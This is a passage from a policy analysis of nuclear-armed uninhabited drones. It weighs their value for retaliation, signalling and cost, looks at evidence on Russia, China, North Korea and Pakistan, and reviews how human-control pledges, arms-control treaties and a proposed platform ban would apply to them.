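However, a drone stays safe only while its fuel lasts. If an attack destroys its runways and tankers, a drone with 60 hours of fuel gives surviving leaders at most 60 hours to decide on retaliation and get an order through, while a missile submarine can wait for weeks. The drone also has to hide from radar and satellites in open sky for days at a time. Horowitz and colleagues expect nuclear-armed drones to improve a state's ability to retaliate only if they can survive an enemy's countermeasures.

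Missiles on trucks are a more serious alternative for most states. They can move between hiding places and wait for months, and an engine failure does not make them crash. An enemy may be able to follow them with surveillance drones and fast image-recognition software, but Horowitz points out that a disarming attack would require the enemy to find every launcher at about the same time, pass on the locations and strike before the trucks moved. He also doubts that an enemy could track whole fleets of missile submarines, because that would take so many sensors.

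A small country with few roads has less space to hide its trucks, and a patrol over the ocean would give it more room. Horowitz thinks long patrols could make retaliation more reliable for states with few nuclear platforms. These states are also likely to have the least money and experience for building a drone that returns reliably.

### Sending a warning

A state may want to show an opponent that it is ready to fight, but without starting a war. It can fly bombers towards a disputed region, leave them there while diplomats talk, and bring them home if the talks succeed. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed drones could stay in place longer and so give leaders more options for signalling.

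Using drones to warn an opponent conflicts with preserving them for retaliation, because the warning works only if the opponent notices the drones, and they are safer if the opponent cannot find them. A state could fly some openly and hide others, but it would then need a larger fleet.

Crewed bombers can also keep up a warning for weeks by flying in rotation. An opponent might even take their warning more seriously than one from a drone patrol, because the government has put its own people in danger rather than only machines and weapons.

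The economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear threats suggests an answer. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, making an accident more likely, until the other gives in. A drone that might stray could put pressure on an opponent in the same way. But the drone's poor reliability would then be part of the threat, and its owners would also be in danger.

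### Saving money

Horowitz and colleagues write that less powerful nuclear states may see drones as cheaper than crewed bombers and able to fly farther. They add that cheaper aircraft are less likely to survive an attack. A stealthy shape, secure radios and a second engine can help a drone hide or keep flying after a fault, but they raise its price.

The state would save on aircrew, but it would still need people to operate the drones. The earlier patrol of ten aircraft, eight hours from base, would require 70 crewed flights a week if each flight lasted 40 hours. If each two-person crew flew once every two weeks, the state would need 280 people. Drones on 80-hour flights would spend a combined total of about 2,100 hours in the air each week. With two operators watching each drone and working 40-hour weeks, the state would need 105 operators. It would need fewer if each pair watched several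 drones, but each drone would then get less attention.

Both kinds of patrol would still use fuel and wear out engines all year. Mobile missiles need guards and drivers, but a truck parked in a forest uses almost no fuel. Drones therefore seem cheaper than a fleet of airborne bombers, but they would probably cost more than missiles on land.

### Replacing officers a leader does not trust

An autocrat may fear his own armed forces as much as a foreign enemy. A bomber crew could defect with its weapons, refuse an order or join a coup. Horowitz argues that such leaders might like robotic forces because a few loyal people could run them from central posts.

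Drones would remove the danger of a crew defecting, but a leader would still depend on the people who operate them from the ground. Autocrats often divide power among rival forces so that none can overthrow them, and Horowitz acknowledges that a single control centre would make this harder. Rebels who captured the centre might take over the whole fleet, even if they could not unlock the bombs.

Officers also have a role in the launch procedure. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that an order from President Vladimir Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. A Russian leader who wanted to act alone would have to change that procedure, whatever aircraft carried the weapons. Silo missiles already let a leader keep weapons under central control, with no crew able to fly them abroad. For a distrustful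 leader, the drone's main advantage over a silo is that it is harder to hit.

### The insecure second-strike hypothesis

Horowitz and colleagues claim that states will accept riskier forms of automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. For example, suppose a drone patrol would raise one state's chance of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack from 95% to 97%, and another's from 30% to 60%, with the same risk of accidents for both. The second state would gain 15 times as much, so it might reasonably accept a patrol that the first would reject.

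What leaders believe matters more here than the true figures. A government that wrongly thinks its missiles are vulnerable may still build the drones.

The hypothesis is plausible but has little evidence. The Soviet Perimeter system fits it, because Soviet leaders feared that an attack would kill them before they could respond. But the 2019 paper uses Perimeter as an example, so the system is not an independent test of the hypothesis. In 2026 Horowitz still called the link between insecurity and automation an empirical question.

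An insecure state also has reasons to refuse such a patrol. If it has only 20 warheads, it would lose a tenth of its arsenal in one crash with two aboard. It could build more missiles or hide them better instead. Horowitz expects most countries to reject uninhabited nuclear platforms if they believe they would lose control over them. He makes an exception for Russia, which he calls "admittedly a large caveat".

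### Russia

Russia appears to be the only nuclear-armed state outside the United States whose commanders have publicly discussed an uninhabited strategic bomber. In August 2012 Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, the head of its long-range aviation, said that Russia could deploy one "around 2040-2050", according to RIA Novosti's *Russia could deploy unmanned bomber after 2040*.

A later commander, Sergey Kobylash, was more definite, saying in December 2019 that he expected Russia to have an uninhabited strategic bomber by 2040. Trimble's *Russia Reveals Unmanned Bomber Plan For 2040* also reported his statement. C4ISRNET's *Will Russia's nuclear-armed bombers in 2040 be drones* (2020) called the date aspirational and noted that Kobylash had not explicitly mentioned nuclear weapons. At that time, Russia did not have even a smaller armed drone in regular service.

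Little since then suggests that the bomber is close. When Zhikharev spoke, Russia's next bomber, the PAK DA, was due around 2025. By early 2020 the analyst Samuel Bendett was suggesting 2027 and wondering whether it might fly without a crew. In mid-2026 the defence website 19FortyFive described the programme as long delayed and short of machine tools. That year Major General Vladimir Popov, a Russian pilot, said that crewed aircraft would remain the air force's priority for decades, according to TSN's *Russia adopts paired drone tactic*. He described the S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy strike drone, as a possible companion for a two-seat fighter whose second crew member would control the drone.

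An uninhabited nuclear patrol would also break with Russian practice. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. They estimate that about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases and most of the others are on missiles that can launch within minutes.

Russia has the kind of worry the hypothesis describes. Its leaders have long believed that American missile defences could one day weaken their ability to retaliate, and this fear helps explain the Poseidon torpedo. But Russia has responded mainly with one-way weapons. Its generals' remarks are evidence of interest in a bomber in the distant future, but the idea that it would patrol with nuclear weapons is speculation.

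### China, North Korea and Pakistan

According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials fear they would fail to detect a fast, hard-to-see attack on their nuclear forces, while US officials worry more about false alarms. A state with China's fear might well want weapons already in the air. But China has no public plan for an uninhabited nuclear bomber, and it has joined the United States in saying that people should control nuclear weapons. It has also chosen to become more secure by expanding its arsenal, which is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

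North Korea fits the hypothesis better, because it has a small arsenal and a much stronger enemy. In 2023 its state media announced tests of Haeil, an underwater drone that they said could carry a nuclear warhead. Haeil is a one-way weapon, so it shows that North Korea is willing to put a warhead on a drone but not that it wants a recoverable one. The 2019 paper also mentions a speculative report that North Korea might use drones to scatter radioactive material over South Korea, which would not involve a nuclear explosion.

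The evidence for Pakistan is even weaker. Horowitz names it as a state that might feel vulnerable enough to find automation tempting, but cites no programme or official statement. Pakistan already has truck-mounted missiles, and it would have to decide whether a nuclear weapon on a drone over the Arabian Sea would be safer from India than one on a truck at home.

### Are automated threats more convincing?

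An uninhabited platform might also frighten an opponent more than a crewed one, if the opponent believed no human could hold it back. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a related idea in Britain, in experiments on 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament in October 2024.

All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. The threat took one of two forms: either people kept control of the launch, or a computer would launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected NATO's action. Members of the public saw one form, chosen at random, and the politicians saw both in random order. They all estimated how likely Russia was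 to use a nuclear weapon and said whether Britain should defy the threat.

The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | 20% strongly opposed to defying it, up from 10.9% | Support for defying it 9 points lower |
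| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The second experiment used milder wording and dropped the statement that a computer "would make the final decision". Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The politicians' answers are harder to explain. Automation made them more willing to back down, even though they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was automated. Neither explanation has been tested. In their 2026 article,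 Schwartz and Horowitz call changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest".

These findings provide little evidence about ordinary drone patrols. A drone that can attack only after leaders send an order and a code is closer to the human-controlled threat, even though nobody is aboard. Only a drone that would attack in response to a sensor alarm or a loss of contact resembles the automated threat.

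The researchers also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. In a real crisis an opponent might have no such confirmation, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would have good reason to bluff. The threat in the scenario was meant to protect a conquest, whereas the main reason for a patrol is to survive an attack. Nobody appears to have tested whether taking the crew off a patrolling bomber changes how an opponent reacts.

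### Would an opponent see a patrol or an attack?

A patrol could provoke the attack it was meant to survive. Suppose a state normally keeps 10 drones over the ocean and launches 30 more in a crisis so that an enemy cannot destroy them on the ground. The enemy sees dozens of nuclear-capable aircraft take off and cannot tell whether they are escaping or attacking.

Russia's published 2024 nuclear policy, which Kristensen and colleagues reproduce, lists conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or uninhabited vehicles that then cross its border. A few drones over international waters would not meet that condition, but a large launch in a crisis would look like the massive launch it describes, and a navigation fault in several drones at once could then send them across the border.

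Supporters of patrols can answer that aircraft give both sides more time than missiles do. Nobody can call back an intercontinental missile, but a drone 3,000 km from its target takes about five hours to arrive, during which the owner can turn it round and the two governments can talk. The owner can also protect its weapons without deciding to go to war, so it has less reason to fire missiles early for fear of losing them.

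This is a good answer for a patrol that stays far from its target. At 300 km, the drone is half an hour away, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. If it carries cruise missiles, it may not have to come any closer before firing them, and nobody can count on recalling a missile after launch. Horowitz and colleagues list the ability to wait near a target as one of the drone's attractions, but waiting closer leaves everyone less time to react.

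Crewed bombers give leaders the same hours to reconsider as drones do, and a crew that loses its radio can still decide to turn back. A state could reassure its opponent by announcing a patrol area far from the border and keeping its drones inside it, but an enemy planning a surprise attack would then know where to look for them.

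## What do present rules and commitments require?

No publicly known law or treaty forbids any nuclear-armed state from flying a nuclear-armed drone. US nuclear bombers carry crews because of Air Force practice and safety rules for particular aircraft, and officials can change both. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but most of these promises cover only the decision to use the weapons and don't address the loss of a drone carrying them.

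### American bombers

The US Air Force has been sceptical of nuclear-armed drones for years but has not formally ruled them out. In 2013 the planners of its drone fleet doubted that the service would consider using drones for nuclear strikes.

Lieutenant General James Kowalski, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, had similar doubts about flying the next bomber without a crew. He asked whether anyone could be confident that such an expensive aircraft "consistently comes back to a US base" and provides the surety the Air Force needs. He had seen no good argument for leaving out the crew, but he told reporters he was "not particularly vested either way", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so good evidence that the aircraft would return reliably might have changed his mind.

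General Robin Rand, a later head of the same command, said in 2016, "If you had to pin me down, I like the man in the loop," particularly for missions with nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, take him to mean that the new B-21 bomber would always have a crew when it carried nuclear weapons, but acknowledge that his view is not official policy. Rand himself stated only a preference.

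The U.S. Air Force's official fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes the bomber as nuclear-capable and "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, cites a 2015 Pentagon audit showing that, at the start of the programme, the Air Force wanted a mode for flying without a pilot or a way to add that mode quickly.

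In July 2026 the Air Force decided that two pilots would fly the B-21, rather than one pilot and a weapon systems officer. Both options included a crew, so the decision offers little evidence about flying without one. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* gives the bomber's missions and the wish to keep officers with combat experience as reasons, but not control of nuclear weapons. The Air Force does seem to be preparing for long flights with people aboard, however. General Stephen Davis, who now leads Global Strike Command, told Trevithick's publication in January that the B-21 would have a toilet and room to rest and prepare food.

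### Does any American rule forbid the flight?

Safety rules effectively require a crew aboard the two bombers that carry US nuclear weapons today, the B-2A and B-52H. At least two qualified crew members must be in a loaded aircraft while it taxis, so neither bomber could legally leave for a nuclear patrol without a crew.

Those rules do not cover the B-21, which will need its own before it can carry nuclear weapons. If the new rules copy the B-2's, they will rule out uninhabited nuclear flights. But the Pentagon official who approves them could approve different ones later, and no publicly known law would prevent that. The United States therefore has no general ban on such flights, though they would need permission that nobody is known to have given.

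The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban uninhabited nuclear launch platforms either. In its original 2012 form, it required that an armed drone that lost communications not choose and attack new targets by itself. A drone could meet this requirement by returning home or by continuing to a target its operators had already chosen.

### What have governments promised?

The fairest way to test the general promises is to apply them to a cautiously designed drone. Its bombs would need a code from outside, two people on the ground would have to consent to each release, and its software would bring it home whenever it lost its link, even after an order to attack. A less cautious drone that lost its link would carry out an order it had already received.

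In 2022 the United States made one of the promises in its Nuclear Posture Review, Britain made another in its defence strategy for artificial intelligence, and the two made a third jointly with France. Congress later added wording to an annual defence act, as the former US official Pranay Vaddi describes in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued matching statements.

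The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. The latest promise came from a meeting in November 2026, where Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

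| Promise | Key words | Does the cautious drone comply? | Does the less cautious drone comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use | Yes | Probably |
| Britain, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Doubtful while the link is down | Doubtful while the link is down |
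| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "maintain human control" | Yes, if this means control of the decision | Probably, on the same reading |
| US defence act | "positive human actions" in carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Yes | Yes, if operators acted before the link failed |
| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution, 2025 | "human control and oversight" of command, control and communications systems | Doubtful while the link is down | Doubtful while the link is down |
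| United States and China, 2026, in Bessent's account | No major military operation "without a human being involved" | Yes | Yes |

The word "terminate" in the American promise probably refers to the President's decision to end nuclear attacks. If it meant that someone must always be able to call off an attack, the less cautious drone would break the promise once it lost its link, but so would ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall in flight. The United States made the promise while keeping hundreds of those missiles ready to launch. Depp and Scharre also point out that the Pentagon has not explained which actions are "critical", or how far down the chain of command they extend.

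Britain's promise is harder to interpret because of the words "at all times". A prime minister cannot be certain of reaching a submarine on patrol, and its crew may have to open a letter from a prime minister who has since died. If Britain considers this political control, it could argue that a drone out of contact for an hour is under political control too. However, the drone, unlike the submarine, has no one aboard to carry out the prime minister's wishes.

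The UN resolution is the only one of these texts that mentions communications systems, so it comes closest to covering a lost link. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

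Three of these governments had already promised human control, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote against it. The United States' objection that a UN resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" was about a separate resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

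### How far do the promises reach?

Vaddi argues that the American defence act goes further than the other commitments. He reads "positive human actions" to mean that commanders who carry out a President's order must also be in the loop. A drone's ground operators could still meet this standard, because they would authenticate the order and consent to the release.

A bill from April 2023 might be stricter, because it would deny funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Operators who could see only what the drone's own software showed them might not have meaningful control, even if they pressed every button. Depp and Scharre see a 1980s law as a possible model. It required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. Unlike a policy statement, a law would bind later administrations. But if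 Congress copied this wording for nuclear weapons, the law would again cover the decision to use them and not the patrol.

Chris McGuire, another former official, suggested the American promise while working at the White House in 2021. He recalls in ChinaTalk that Pentagon staff found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He thinks the President must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He expects that once a nuclear war has begun, leaders will delegate many decisions, perhaps some of them to AI.

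His view is personal, and the American promise applies "in all cases". But his view raises a problem for drones meant for a second strike, because they would carry out their main task after nuclear weapons had exploded, when even someone who helped write the promise expects human control to weaken.

The 2024 US-China statement is narrower still. Vaddi considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence, but he would not call it an agreement. Its 2026 successor is even less clear, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. A drone patrol would involve dozens of people, so it would easily satisfy Bessent's description.

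On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made a more demanding appeal. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that the weapons themselves are under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). If this means continuous control, a drone would fail to meet the standard whenever it lost its communications link. The treaty bans nuclear weapons on any platform but binds only the countries that have joined it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

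Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons may eventually produce relevant rules. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed in November 2026 to develop rules by 2028, though Russian opposition weakened the outcome. If the rules cover only weapons that choose their own targets, they will not cover a nuclear drone whose targets people have chosen.

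### Why a promise about use can miss the platform

Most of these commitments apply when someone decides to use a weapon, but a patrol begins before that decision, as Depp and Scharre point out.

If a drone carrying two locked nuclear bombs strayed across a border and crashed, a foreign government would have the bombs, even though the drone's owners would have kept their promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

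Depp and Scharre report that in 2017 US Army operators in southern Arizona lost contact with a tactical drone, much smaller than the platforms considered here, and it flew more than 600 miles (about 970 km) to Denver. If it had been carrying locked nuclear weapons over another country, the loss of contact would not have meant that the United States had let a machine decide to use them.

### When does a drone count as a missile?

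Arms control treaties have dealt with aircraft and missiles more directly. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. It defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban applied to those that deliver weapons.

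Russia argued that American armed drones fitted this definition. A Reaper takes off from the ground, has wings and no crew, and carries weapons. The United States replied that a missile makes a one-way trip, whereas a drone comes back and can fly again.

The treaty's wording gave Russia some support, because the definition did not mention returning. But the American reading fits the treaty's purpose better. The negotiators were trying to eliminate missiles, and the treaty did not ban aircraft that fly home after dropping weapons. Russia also had a reason to press the complaint, since the United States was accusing it of violating the same treaty with a new cruise missile. The treaty ended in 2019 with the drone dispute unresolved.

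The American argument would also have protected a recoverable nuclear drone. A one-way drone launched from the ground with a nuclear warhead would have broken the treaty if its range was within the banned limits, but a drone that carried the same warhead as a bomb and was meant to return would not have. American treaty lawyers thought returning made a drone more like an ordinary aircraft, while Depp and Scharre think it makes an uninhabited nuclear patrol possible.

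### How treaties counted bombers

Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons limited bombers rather than banning them, and often counted fewer warheads than the bombers could carry. The 1991 START treaty counted up to 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads each, although each could carry up to 20. A bomber without those missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

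New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors could not rely on counting what was aboard. Supporters of counting fewer weapons than a bomber can carry argued that bombers are less suited than missiles to a surprise attack because they are slow and leaders can recall them. The recall argument would be weaker for a drone, because recalling it depends on its communications link.

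New START classed a bomber as heavy if its range exceeded 8,000 km or it could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The definition did not require a crew. A drone that flew at 600 km/h for 80 hours would cover 48,000 km, so a nuclear version would almost certainly have counted as a heavy bomber.

Ten such U.S. drones on patrol with two bombs each would have counted as only ten of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed, even though they carried 20 bombs. They would also have counted as ten of the 700 deployed missiles and bombers it allowed. The treaty would therefore have limited the size of a drone fleet without requiring anyone aboard.

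New START expired in early 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, noted in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that it was the last treaty capping the two largest arsenals. The treaty's inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Without the treaty, no agreed limit applies to American or Russian nuclear bombers, with or without crews.

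### What is left?

A few older agreements still matter, though none was designed for drones. The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans its members from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast, so it would rule out a fixed nuclear launcher there. The United States, Russia, Britain and China are all members.

The Seabed Treaty might allow an uninhabited submarine that rests on the bottom but can move under its own power. When the United States joined the treaty, it took the view that a vessel able to navigate above the seabed counts as a ship, even while resting on the bottom. A state that wanted to hide nuclear weapons there would therefore have good reason to put them on a vessel that can move.

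In another agreement from 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war. The agreement has no expiry date. But it might not cover a stray drone with locked bombs, because the drone's owners could say that a detonation was impossible.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could help if a drone's software sent it off course, but it would not stop either country from launching the drone.

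### A ban on the platform

Depp and Scharre propose that the US Defense Department declare that it will not put nuclear weapons on "two-way, recoverable uncrewed platforms", whether aircraft or undersea vehicles. The United States could then explain the danger to other nuclear powers and encourage them to do the same. They compare this approach with the US decision to give up debris-causing tests of anti-satellite weapons.

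This rule would cover the flight that the other promises don't cover. Nobody would have to work out whether software or a person was in control at a given moment, because the drone could not carry nuclear weapons. The United States would give up little for now, since it plans to fly the B-21 with two pilots. A country that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack might have to give up more.

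Their reason for the ban is too broad. They argue that surety can be maintained only by "direct, physical human control" of nuclear weapons until someone decides to strike. Taken literally, this would also count against silo missiles, whose crews sit kilometres away. A better reason is that a drone can leave its owners' territory and has to find its own way back if the link fails.

The proposal also leaves out one of the systems that most worries its proponents. They describe Russia's Poseidon torpedo as a platform that could in principle go on patrol, but there is no public evidence that Russia could recover it. Russia might therefore accept a ban on recoverable platforms and keep Poseidon. A ban on any uninhabited nuclear vehicle that can wait before attacking would close this gap, but it might also cover some cruise missiles, which nuclear powers would be less willing to give up.

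### What would the ban have to define?

A ban would need a clear test for when an aircraft is uninhabited. Passengers who could not reach the weapons controls would not provide the control that a bomber crew does. The rule could require two qualified people aboard who can turn the aircraft round and make its weapons safe. But a state might ask why one pilot would not be enough, particularly since one of the two might be asleep during part of a long flight.

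"Autonomous" is even harder to define. McGuire would support a "bright line" against fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Horowitz and colleagues use "full autonomy" for a system that performs tasks without human supervision for a period of time. By that definition, a patrolling drone becomes fully autonomous whenever it loses its link. If the definition depended on who chooses the target, the same drone would never be fully autonomous. A ban that depends only on whether anyone is aboard avoids this problem.

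Aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons create another difficulty. The Air Force may eventually want to fly one of them, the B-21, without a crew on conventional missions. A ban on the aircraft would be unacceptable, so the rule would have to forbid only flying it with nuclear weapons and no crew aboard. Whether a particular bomber was legal could then change from one flight to the next.

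### Could anyone check?

A rival could not reliably tell from outside whether a B-21 carried a nuclear bomb or whether it had a pilot. Inspectors could watch the crew board, but that would confirm a crew only on the flights they attended. They could also ask to examine the flight software, but no state would willingly show that to a rival.

Access to the aircraft did not settle every dispute under New START. The United States removed nuclear equipment from about 40 B-52s so that they would no longer count under the treaty, but Russia complained that it could not confirm they were unable to carry nuclear weapons. The objection may have been partly political, but it concerned an old aircraft far less secret than the B-21.

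A drone with no cockpit would be easier to check than a bomber that can fly with or without a crew. The owner could agree not to fit the drone with nuclear release equipment or the wiring for nuclear consent signals. Inspectors could examine a sample of the drones and use radiation detectors to confirm that the objects they carried were not nuclear weapons. New START allowed detectors for a similar purpose. A ban could therefore be fairly strict about purpose-built drones, while relying much more on trust for bombers with optional crews.

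A promise not to put nuclear weapons on drones could be useful even if nobody can fully verify it. To fly nuclear weapons on a drone, a state would have to certify the aircraft, write new procedures, train ground crews and move warheads to the base. A rival's intelligence agencies might notice some of this. If the state avoided practising to keep the secret, it would have to rely on an untested system in a crisis. The state's own engineers would also know not to design nuclear equipment for the drone, before such equipment existed and someone wanted to use it.

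### From a principle to a procedure

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) see only "modest progress" since their original proposal. They consider the 2024 US-China statement a valuable first step, and they report that the Pentagon gives AI in nuclear operations low priority compared with its other uses of AI.

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, also called the 2024 statement a starting point. In September 2026 he said he hoped that Trump and Xi would begin turning it into concrete measures (Shanahan, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). He thought the greatest danger might come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, rather than from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons. In November *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the Arms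 Control Association's magazine, called for agreements that turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

The United States already uses two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar, to confirm a possible missile attack. Depp and Scharre ask whether AI in nuclear operations should similarly require two systems with different algorithms and training data. A comparable rule for drones might require two independent sources to confirm a drone's position before anyone could unlock its bombs.

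If states rejected a complete ban, an agreement could set rules for patrols. It could limit how long a drone may fly without contact, and require that the operators' consent lapse when the link fails and that the owner report a stray drone within minutes. Each rule is more specific than "human control", and a government could test its own drones against them. But a rival would find them even harder to verify than a ban, because most depend on software.
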